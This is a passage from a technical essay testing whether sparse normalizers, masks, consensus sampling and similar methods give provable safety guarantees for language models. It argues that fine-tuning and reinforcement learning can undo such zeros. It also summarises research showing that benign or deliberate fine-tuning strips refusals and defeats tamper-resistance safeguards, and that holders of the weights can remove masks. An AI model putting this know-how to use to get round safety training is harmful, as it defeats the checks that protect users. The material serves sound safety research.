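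The method also depends on how much the models' distributions overlap. The program abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the sum, over all possible texts, of the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, $Z$ is at least 0.1, so the program abstains at most 35 percent of the time with $R=10$. Getting this limit below 10 percent takes 22 rounds, which more than doubles the bound on the risk.

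For long texts, the overlap can be far smaller. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even language models trained with identical methods overlapped very little. They expect better results for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula. Sparsity can reduce the overlap further, because a model that assigns zero probability to a harmful text may also assign zero probability to harmless texts that other models would write.

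The published test with real models avoids this problem. Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images. One source embedded a fictitious credit card number, invisible to people, in each of its images and assigned zero probability to all other images. The other two sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they overlapped completely. In this setup $Z$ is one half, and the predicted abstention rate is $0.5^R$.

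| Rounds | Predicted abstention | Measured abstention, 30 prompts | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 0 |

The results are consistent with the theory, but they cover only 30 prompts. They don't show how often the method would abstain with models from different developers.

### An answer every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, the program selects up to $s$ of the rejected answers, choosing those that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the $m-s$ highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the largest sum.

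The price is a second term in the bound:

$$P(H\mid x)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}P_i(H\mid x)+(1-Z)^R\cdot\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the answer is harmful when the program has to choose among rejected answers. The paper treats the term containing $(1-Z)^R$ as negligible because $Z$ is above zero and $R$ can grow, but the term becomes small only when $R$ is much larger than $1/Z$. If the overlap is so small that $Z$ is one in a million, $(1-Z)^R$ is still 0.99999 after ten rounds, and the bound is hardly better than $\rho$.

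After this change, the program can return a text even if the safe models give it zero probability. With $R=1$, it returns the first answer it draws, whether it accepts that answer or not, which is the same as sampling from a model picked at random. With more rounds, all the draws may still come from the unsafe model. For three models and five rounds, the chance of this is one in 243. If the unsafe model writes only harmful texts, the program will return one at least 0.4 percent of the time, even if both safe models give all of them zero probability.

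In experiments with simulated unsafe models, the new method had a "safe rate" of 77.4 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for ordinary consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of all runs that ended with an answer from a safe model, so abstaining lowers it, and ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 75.8 percent of runs. By subtraction, about 12 percent of runs with ordinary consensus sampling ended with an answer from an unsafe model, compared with about 23 percent with the new method. The new method is clearly better for someone who wants an answer every time, but it seems to be worse for someone who wants to avoid harmful text.

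### "Almost surely" safe

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim than any made for these methods. It presents InferenceGuard as a way to get safe answers "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one". But in probability theory, "almost surely" means with a probability of exactly one, which leaves no exceptions when answers have a maximum length. A probability that approaches one may never reach it, and even a tiny remaining risk adds up over many queries.

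InferenceGuard searches for a good answer without changing the language model's weights. The language model writes many 32-token continuations, and a trained scoring model rates how harmful each one is. Every answer starts with a safety budget of 10, which harmful text uses up. The scores can't be negative, so later text can't restore the budget. An answer that exhausts its budget gets a large penalty. InferenceGuard keeps the best quarter of the continuations and extends them in the same way. If the scoring model can rate only complete answers, a small extra network predicts whether the budget will last.

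The theorem behind the claim concerns an ideal version with an infinite penalty. It assumes that an optimal method of choosing tokens exists and has a finite expected cost. If the optimal method had any chance of exceeding the budget, its expected cost would be infinite, so that chance must be zero. The argument is correct, but it assumes that the search has found the optimum.

The actual program samples a limited number of continuations and may not find a safe one. If one in 100 continuations is safe, the chance that 128 independent samples, the smaller of the two settings tested, include no safe continuation is 28 percent. With 512 samples, the larger setting, the chance is 0.6 percent. More samples reduce the chance further, but no finite number makes it zero. When the last retry also fails, the published algorithm continues with the unsafe continuations and returns the best answer it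 has. Returning a fixed refusal instead would ensure that no answer exceeds the budget, as measured by the cost model.

The tests used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04 percent of the answers stayed within the budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, all answers did. If the test used each of the dataset's 3,400 test prompts once, the Beaver result supports an upper bound of about 0.09 percent on the average risk for similar prompts. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so a harmful answer that it misclassified as safe would have passed both steps. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so the measured rates don't apply when an attacker chooses the prompts.

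## What fine-tuning does to the zeros

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes the logits after every prompt, including prompts outside the new training data. A zero that depends on the logits can therefore disappear even if nobody is attacking the model. How easily this happens depends partly on how the training loss treats a token whose probability is exactly zero.

### When an excluded token is the target

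Training moves each logit a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the size of the step is proportional to the slope of the loss. For a reference token $r$ and support $S$, the sparsemax loss was

$$L(z;r)=-z_r+\tfrac12\sum_{j\in S}\big(z_j^2-\tau^2\big)+\tfrac12$$

Take a token $v$ in the support. Raising its logit changes $\tfrac12z_v^2$, which has a slope of $z_v$. It also raises the threshold. Martins and Astudillo show that τ rises by $1/|S|$ for each unit added to the logit. The term $-\tfrac12\tau^2$ occurs $|S|$ times, so the rise in τ contributes a slope of $-\tau$. The total is $z_v-\tau$, which is the token's probability. For a token outside the support, nothing in the sum changes, so the slope is zero, and so is the token's probability. The term $-z_r$ subtracts 1 for the reference token. All the slopes together are therefore

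$$\nabla_z L=p-e_r$$

where $e_r$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. An excluded token gets no direct push while another token is the target. If it is the target itself, its slope is −1, the strongest push this loss can give.

In the running example, the logits are 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and −1.0. Suppose training can move each logit freely with a step size of 0.1, and the target is the fourth token, which starts far below the threshold. Its logit rises by 0.1 per step. The probabilities of the tokens in the support sum to one, so their logits fall by a total of 0.1 per step, which lowers the threshold.

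| Steps | Threshold | Fourth token's logit | Third token, sparsemax | Fourth token, sparsemax | Fourth token, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.300 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.900 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 9 | 0.867 | −0.1 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 16 | 0.633 | 0.6 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 17 | 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.179 | 0.075 | 0.176 |

The third token enters the support at the ninth step and the fourth at the 17th. The third token is never the target and its logit is still 0.9, but it enters because the threshold has dropped below that logit. Removing harmful text from the training data therefore doesn't ensure that harmful tokens stay excluded.

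The last column shows the same training with softmax, where the loss gradient has the same form but uses softmax probabilities. The fourth token becomes more likely at every step, so a developer who samples often enough can see the risk grow. With sparsemax, the fourth token would never appear during the first 16 steps, however many samples the developer drew, and then it would suddenly make up 7.5 percent of samples.

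When the target is a refusal, the gradient of the sparsemax loss becomes zero once the refusal's score is at least 1 higher than every other score. The alternatives then have a probability of exactly zero, but the loss doesn't widen the gap further to provide a safety margin.

### Pushes through shared weights

In a real network, the logits are not free. They all depend on the same context vector $h$, so a change in $h$ moves all of them at once. If the token vectors $w_v$ stay fixed and training moves $h$ directly with step size $\epsilon$, the logit of any token $u$ changes by

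$$\Delta z_u=\epsilon\; w_u\cdot\Big(w_r-\sum_{v}p(v)\,w_v\Big)$$

This can be positive for an excluded token that is never a target. Suppose that the context vector is (0, 1) and that there are three tokens:

| Token | Vector | Logit before | Logit after one step | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current favourite | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Target | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
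| Bystander | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 |

One step of size 0.1 moves the context vector to (0.2, 0.8). The bystander's logit rises along with the target's because their vectors are similar. The bystander then gets a nonzero probability while the target's probability is still zero.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a related effect in softmax models trained on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Even when both answers are single tokens, training can shift probability from the preferred token to other tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's.

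If training continued on the same context, the loss would push the bystander token's probability back down, because it is now above zero. Requests missing from the training data get no such correction. Fine-tuning on cooking questions changes weights the model also uses to answer a request for a weapon, but the loss doesn't include that answer.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token's expected reinforcement is proportional to its current probability, because training can reward only what the model samples. A token with a probability of one in a million gets a direct reward at most about once in a million draws, and a token with a probability of exactly zero never gets one,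 however high the reward would be.

Penalties work differently under the two normalizers. Under softmax, penalizing the sampled token raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. In the running example, with a step size of 0.1, a penalty on the first token raises the second token's logit by 0.033, the third's by 0.016 and the fourth's by 0.002. Peng and colleagues note that most of the increase therefore goes to tokens that are already likely. But a harmful token's logit also rises slightly whenever training penalizes another token.

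Under sparsemax, neither rewards nor penalties can give an excluded token a nonzero probability if the logits are free parameters. The gradients of the sparsemax probabilities, which Martins and Astudillo derive, are zero for excluded tokens and sum to zero over the support. Each update therefore leaves the excluded logits and the total of the supported logits unchanged. The amounts by which the supported logits exceed the old threshold still add up to at least one, so the new threshold can't be lower than the old one. Excluded tokens stay below it, so the support can shrink but not grow.

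Shared weights remove this protection too. Rewarding a harmless opening can raise the score of an excluded token with a similar vector, as it did for the bystander above. Once the token enters the support, the model can sample it, and a mistaken judge can then reward it directly.

Exact zeros from truncation also cause a technical problem. *Stale but Stable* (2026) considers a setup in which one program samples the answers and another updates the weights. If the sampling program uses top-p, the tokens it cuts have zero probability there, but the training program's softmax still gives them some. The correction for differences between the two programs then breaks down. One remedy is to record which tokens the sampler cut and set their logits to minus infinity during training as well. The paper's experiments instead sample without truncation. A model trained this way has every token available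 throughout training, and any zeros from truncation appear only at deployment.

### Answers gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash?* measures how reinforcement learning changes which problems a model can solve. It calls the set of solvable problems the model's "empirical support", and counts a problem as solvable if at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers is correct. This differs from the support of a probability distribution, which, as the paper notes, training leaves unchanged under plain softmax.

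*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares several models with the versions their training started from. In the paper's 2026 revision, the small reasoning model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 are outside mathematics.

These losses are easy to miss because the trained models are usually better on the first try. On a task about counting animals' legs, an earlier version of ProRL solved 28 percent of questions with one attempt per question, while its starting model solved 4 percent. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40 percent and the ProRL version only 30 percent.

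Supervised training, which learns from given answers, gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning, starting from the same model and using the same set of problems, lost more than it gained on four of them. On the Minerva test, supervised training gained 28 questions and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. A plausible explanation is that supervised training's gradient pushes hardest on target tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas reinforcement learning can't reinforce such a token until the model samples it. However, Wu and colleagues compared complete training methods and didn't isolate the cause.

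None of the lost questions is evidence of an exact zero. The smallest models had 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question, and by the $3/n$ rule, failing all of them is still consistent with a success rate of about one in 2,700. Sampling with top-p = 0.95 may have made some correct answers impossible during the test, but a count of failures can't distinguish these from answers that were merely rare. Reinforcement learning that rewards refusals could similarly make harmful answers disappear from tests while leaving them possible.

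### Scores that adapt to the threshold

No one seems to have directly measured how fine-tuning changes the zeros in a chatbot's sparse output layer. The nearest evidence comes from an October 2026 experiment on a different part of the network. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The router normally passes the token to the two highest-scoring experts. With a sparse normalizer, the second expert can get a weight of exactly zero.

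*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* trained models with one billion weights that differed only in the router's normalizer. 1.5-entmax drops the second expert when its score is at least 2 below the best. The model trained with entmax dropped the second expert in only 0.05 percent of cases, whereas 7.8 percent of the gaps were that large in the model trained with softmax. The entmax router had learned scores that were much closer together. It dropped experts more often early in training, but most of those zeros later disappeared.

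The threshold alone didn't determine the number of zeros either. Sparsemax and normmax, another sparse normalizer, both drop the second expert at a gap of 1, but the trained sparsemax router dropped it in 6.9 percent of cases and the normmax router in 21.3 percent. For both, many gaps ended up close to 1. The paper describes this as consistent with the disappearance of the gradient, since widening a gap beyond 1 no longer changes the router's probabilities. If an output layer behaves similarly, many of its zeros will lie just beyond the threshold, where a small change in the weights can undo them.

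The comparison is limited because choosing the wrong expert is different from producing the wrong word, and because the router's training includes a term that encourages even use of the experts. The experiment also used only one training run per setting. Still, it suggests that a developer can't predict a sparse model's zeros by applying sparsemax to a softmax model's logits, and that zeros counted early in training may not last.

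### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

Models with softmax provide much more evidence on how fine-tuning changes the balance between refusing and complying. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset called Alpaca. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The researchers then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Some versions had received extra safety training beforehand. The table shows the results for Llama:

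| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

Training went through the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, for only 25 updates. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. It protected the refusals fairly well at first, but much less after 5,000 examples. Selecting the data carefully didn't solve the problem either. For the model with 256 safety examples, fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, by one measure, still led to unsafe answers 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent for random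 examples.

General ability also declined, though less. The same model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 52.5 percent after fine-tuning on the 100 examples.

Guo and colleagues also compared logits for the first token of the answer. Before fine-tuning, the best refusal token scored higher on average than the best token that begins a compliant answer. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal token's logit still rose through the network's later layers, but the compliant token's logit rose further and overtook it. A sparse normalizer can exclude the compliant token only if some other token leads it by a wide enough margin, and the refusal token no longer led. The experiment used softmax, so a model trained with a sparse loss might have different logits, but nothing in that loss would keep the refusal token ahead.

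The damage was easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0 percent, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This is useful for developers who control the last round of training, but less reassuring as a guarantee. The 0 percent covers only the answers sampled in the test, and the model had also scored 0 percent before the fine-tuning that damaged it.

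*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found similar losses in three models that take spoken input. When the harmless training data resembled harmful content, the success rate of attacks rose from single digits to as much as 87.12 percent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work for why fine-tuning weakens safety. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, it may depend on a small share of the weights, and the model may tend to return to behavior learned in its original training, which used much more text.

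### Deliberate tampering and built-in safeguards

An attacker can choose training data that does more damage than cooking questions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data and changes to a model's internal activations. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most 10 percent. A second program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

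Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86.

Five of the 21 models had safeguards designed to resist some kind of attack. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during safety training and teaches the model to resist it. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also made the model much less capable. Even before any attack, the protected model scored 18 percent on the general test instead of about 45. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published safeguards to three models themselves. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

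Some safeguards helped against a weaker attacker. When the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, a method called Booster cut the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers had tuned its settings. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Hossain and colleagues cite a review with a similar finding. Developers of safeguards often reported resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers found that the best safeguards lasted only a few hundred.

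These safeguards are meant to shape the weights so that refusals survive fine-tuning. A sparse output layer that learns its zeros from refusals also relies on the weights, and nobody has shown that its zeros would last longer than the refusals these safeguards protect.

### Zeros inside and outside the weights

Fine-tuning can remove a zero that sparsemax or entmax produces, because that zero depends on the weights. It can't remove a mask that blocks a fixed word, because a program applies the mask after the network has computed its logits. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model but runs the result on its own computers, the mask stays in place because the customers can't change that program.

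| Source of the zero | After fine-tuning, with the program unchanged | If the attacker also controls the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax or entmax | May disappear | Attacker can switch to softmax |
| Top-k, top-p or min-p | May move to other tokens | Attacker can switch it off |
| Mask for a fixed pattern | Stays | Attacker can delete it |
| Fixed judge that blocks answers | Stays for everything the judge rejects | Attacker can delete it |
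| VALID with a zero in the guide | Stays | Attacker can skip the check |

The last column applies to anyone who downloads the weights. They can switch to softmax, as Xu and colleagues do in TS2. Hossain and colleagues note that developers cannot enforce safeguards on later fine-tuning once they have released a model's weights.

Some zeros fall between the two groups. For example, the bias of −41 described earlier guarantees a zero only while the logits stay between −20 and 20 before the bias is added. The bias is a weight, so fine-tuning can raise it. Even if the company freezes the bias, training may push the logits outside that range. The zero is permanent only if the program keeps the bias fixed and the logits within the range.

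VALID's bound doesn't depend on the main model, so it still holds after retraining, even if somebody trains that model to give only harmful answers. In one test, Emde and colleagues used a main model they had fine-tuned on Shakespeare, and the proof needed no assumptions about that training. Retraining can make the system less useful, though, because VALID rejects more of the main model's answers as that model moves away from the guide's subject.

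The check must use the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer. Suppose the guide gives a harmful 50-token answer a probability of $10^{-50}$, and the operator has set $k=1$ and allows one attempt. The answer passes only if its probability under the main model is at most about $10^{-35}$. Now suppose fine-tuning raises this probability from $10^{-60}$ to one half. The program rejects the answer if it computes the ratio with the new weights, but if it still uses the old weights, it accepts the answer and the user sees it half the time. A service that stores many fine-tuned versions of a model could make this mistake by loading the wrong one for the check.

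If the guide gives an answer zero probability, even this mistake would do no harm, because the program rejects the answer whatever probability the main model gives it. But the guide, like a mask, must be protected from training. If its developers update it with new documents, the gradient argument applies to it too, and an excluded token may return after a few steps. Any proof that the guide gives harmful texts zero probability covers one fixed set of weights, so the developers would have to repeat it after every update.
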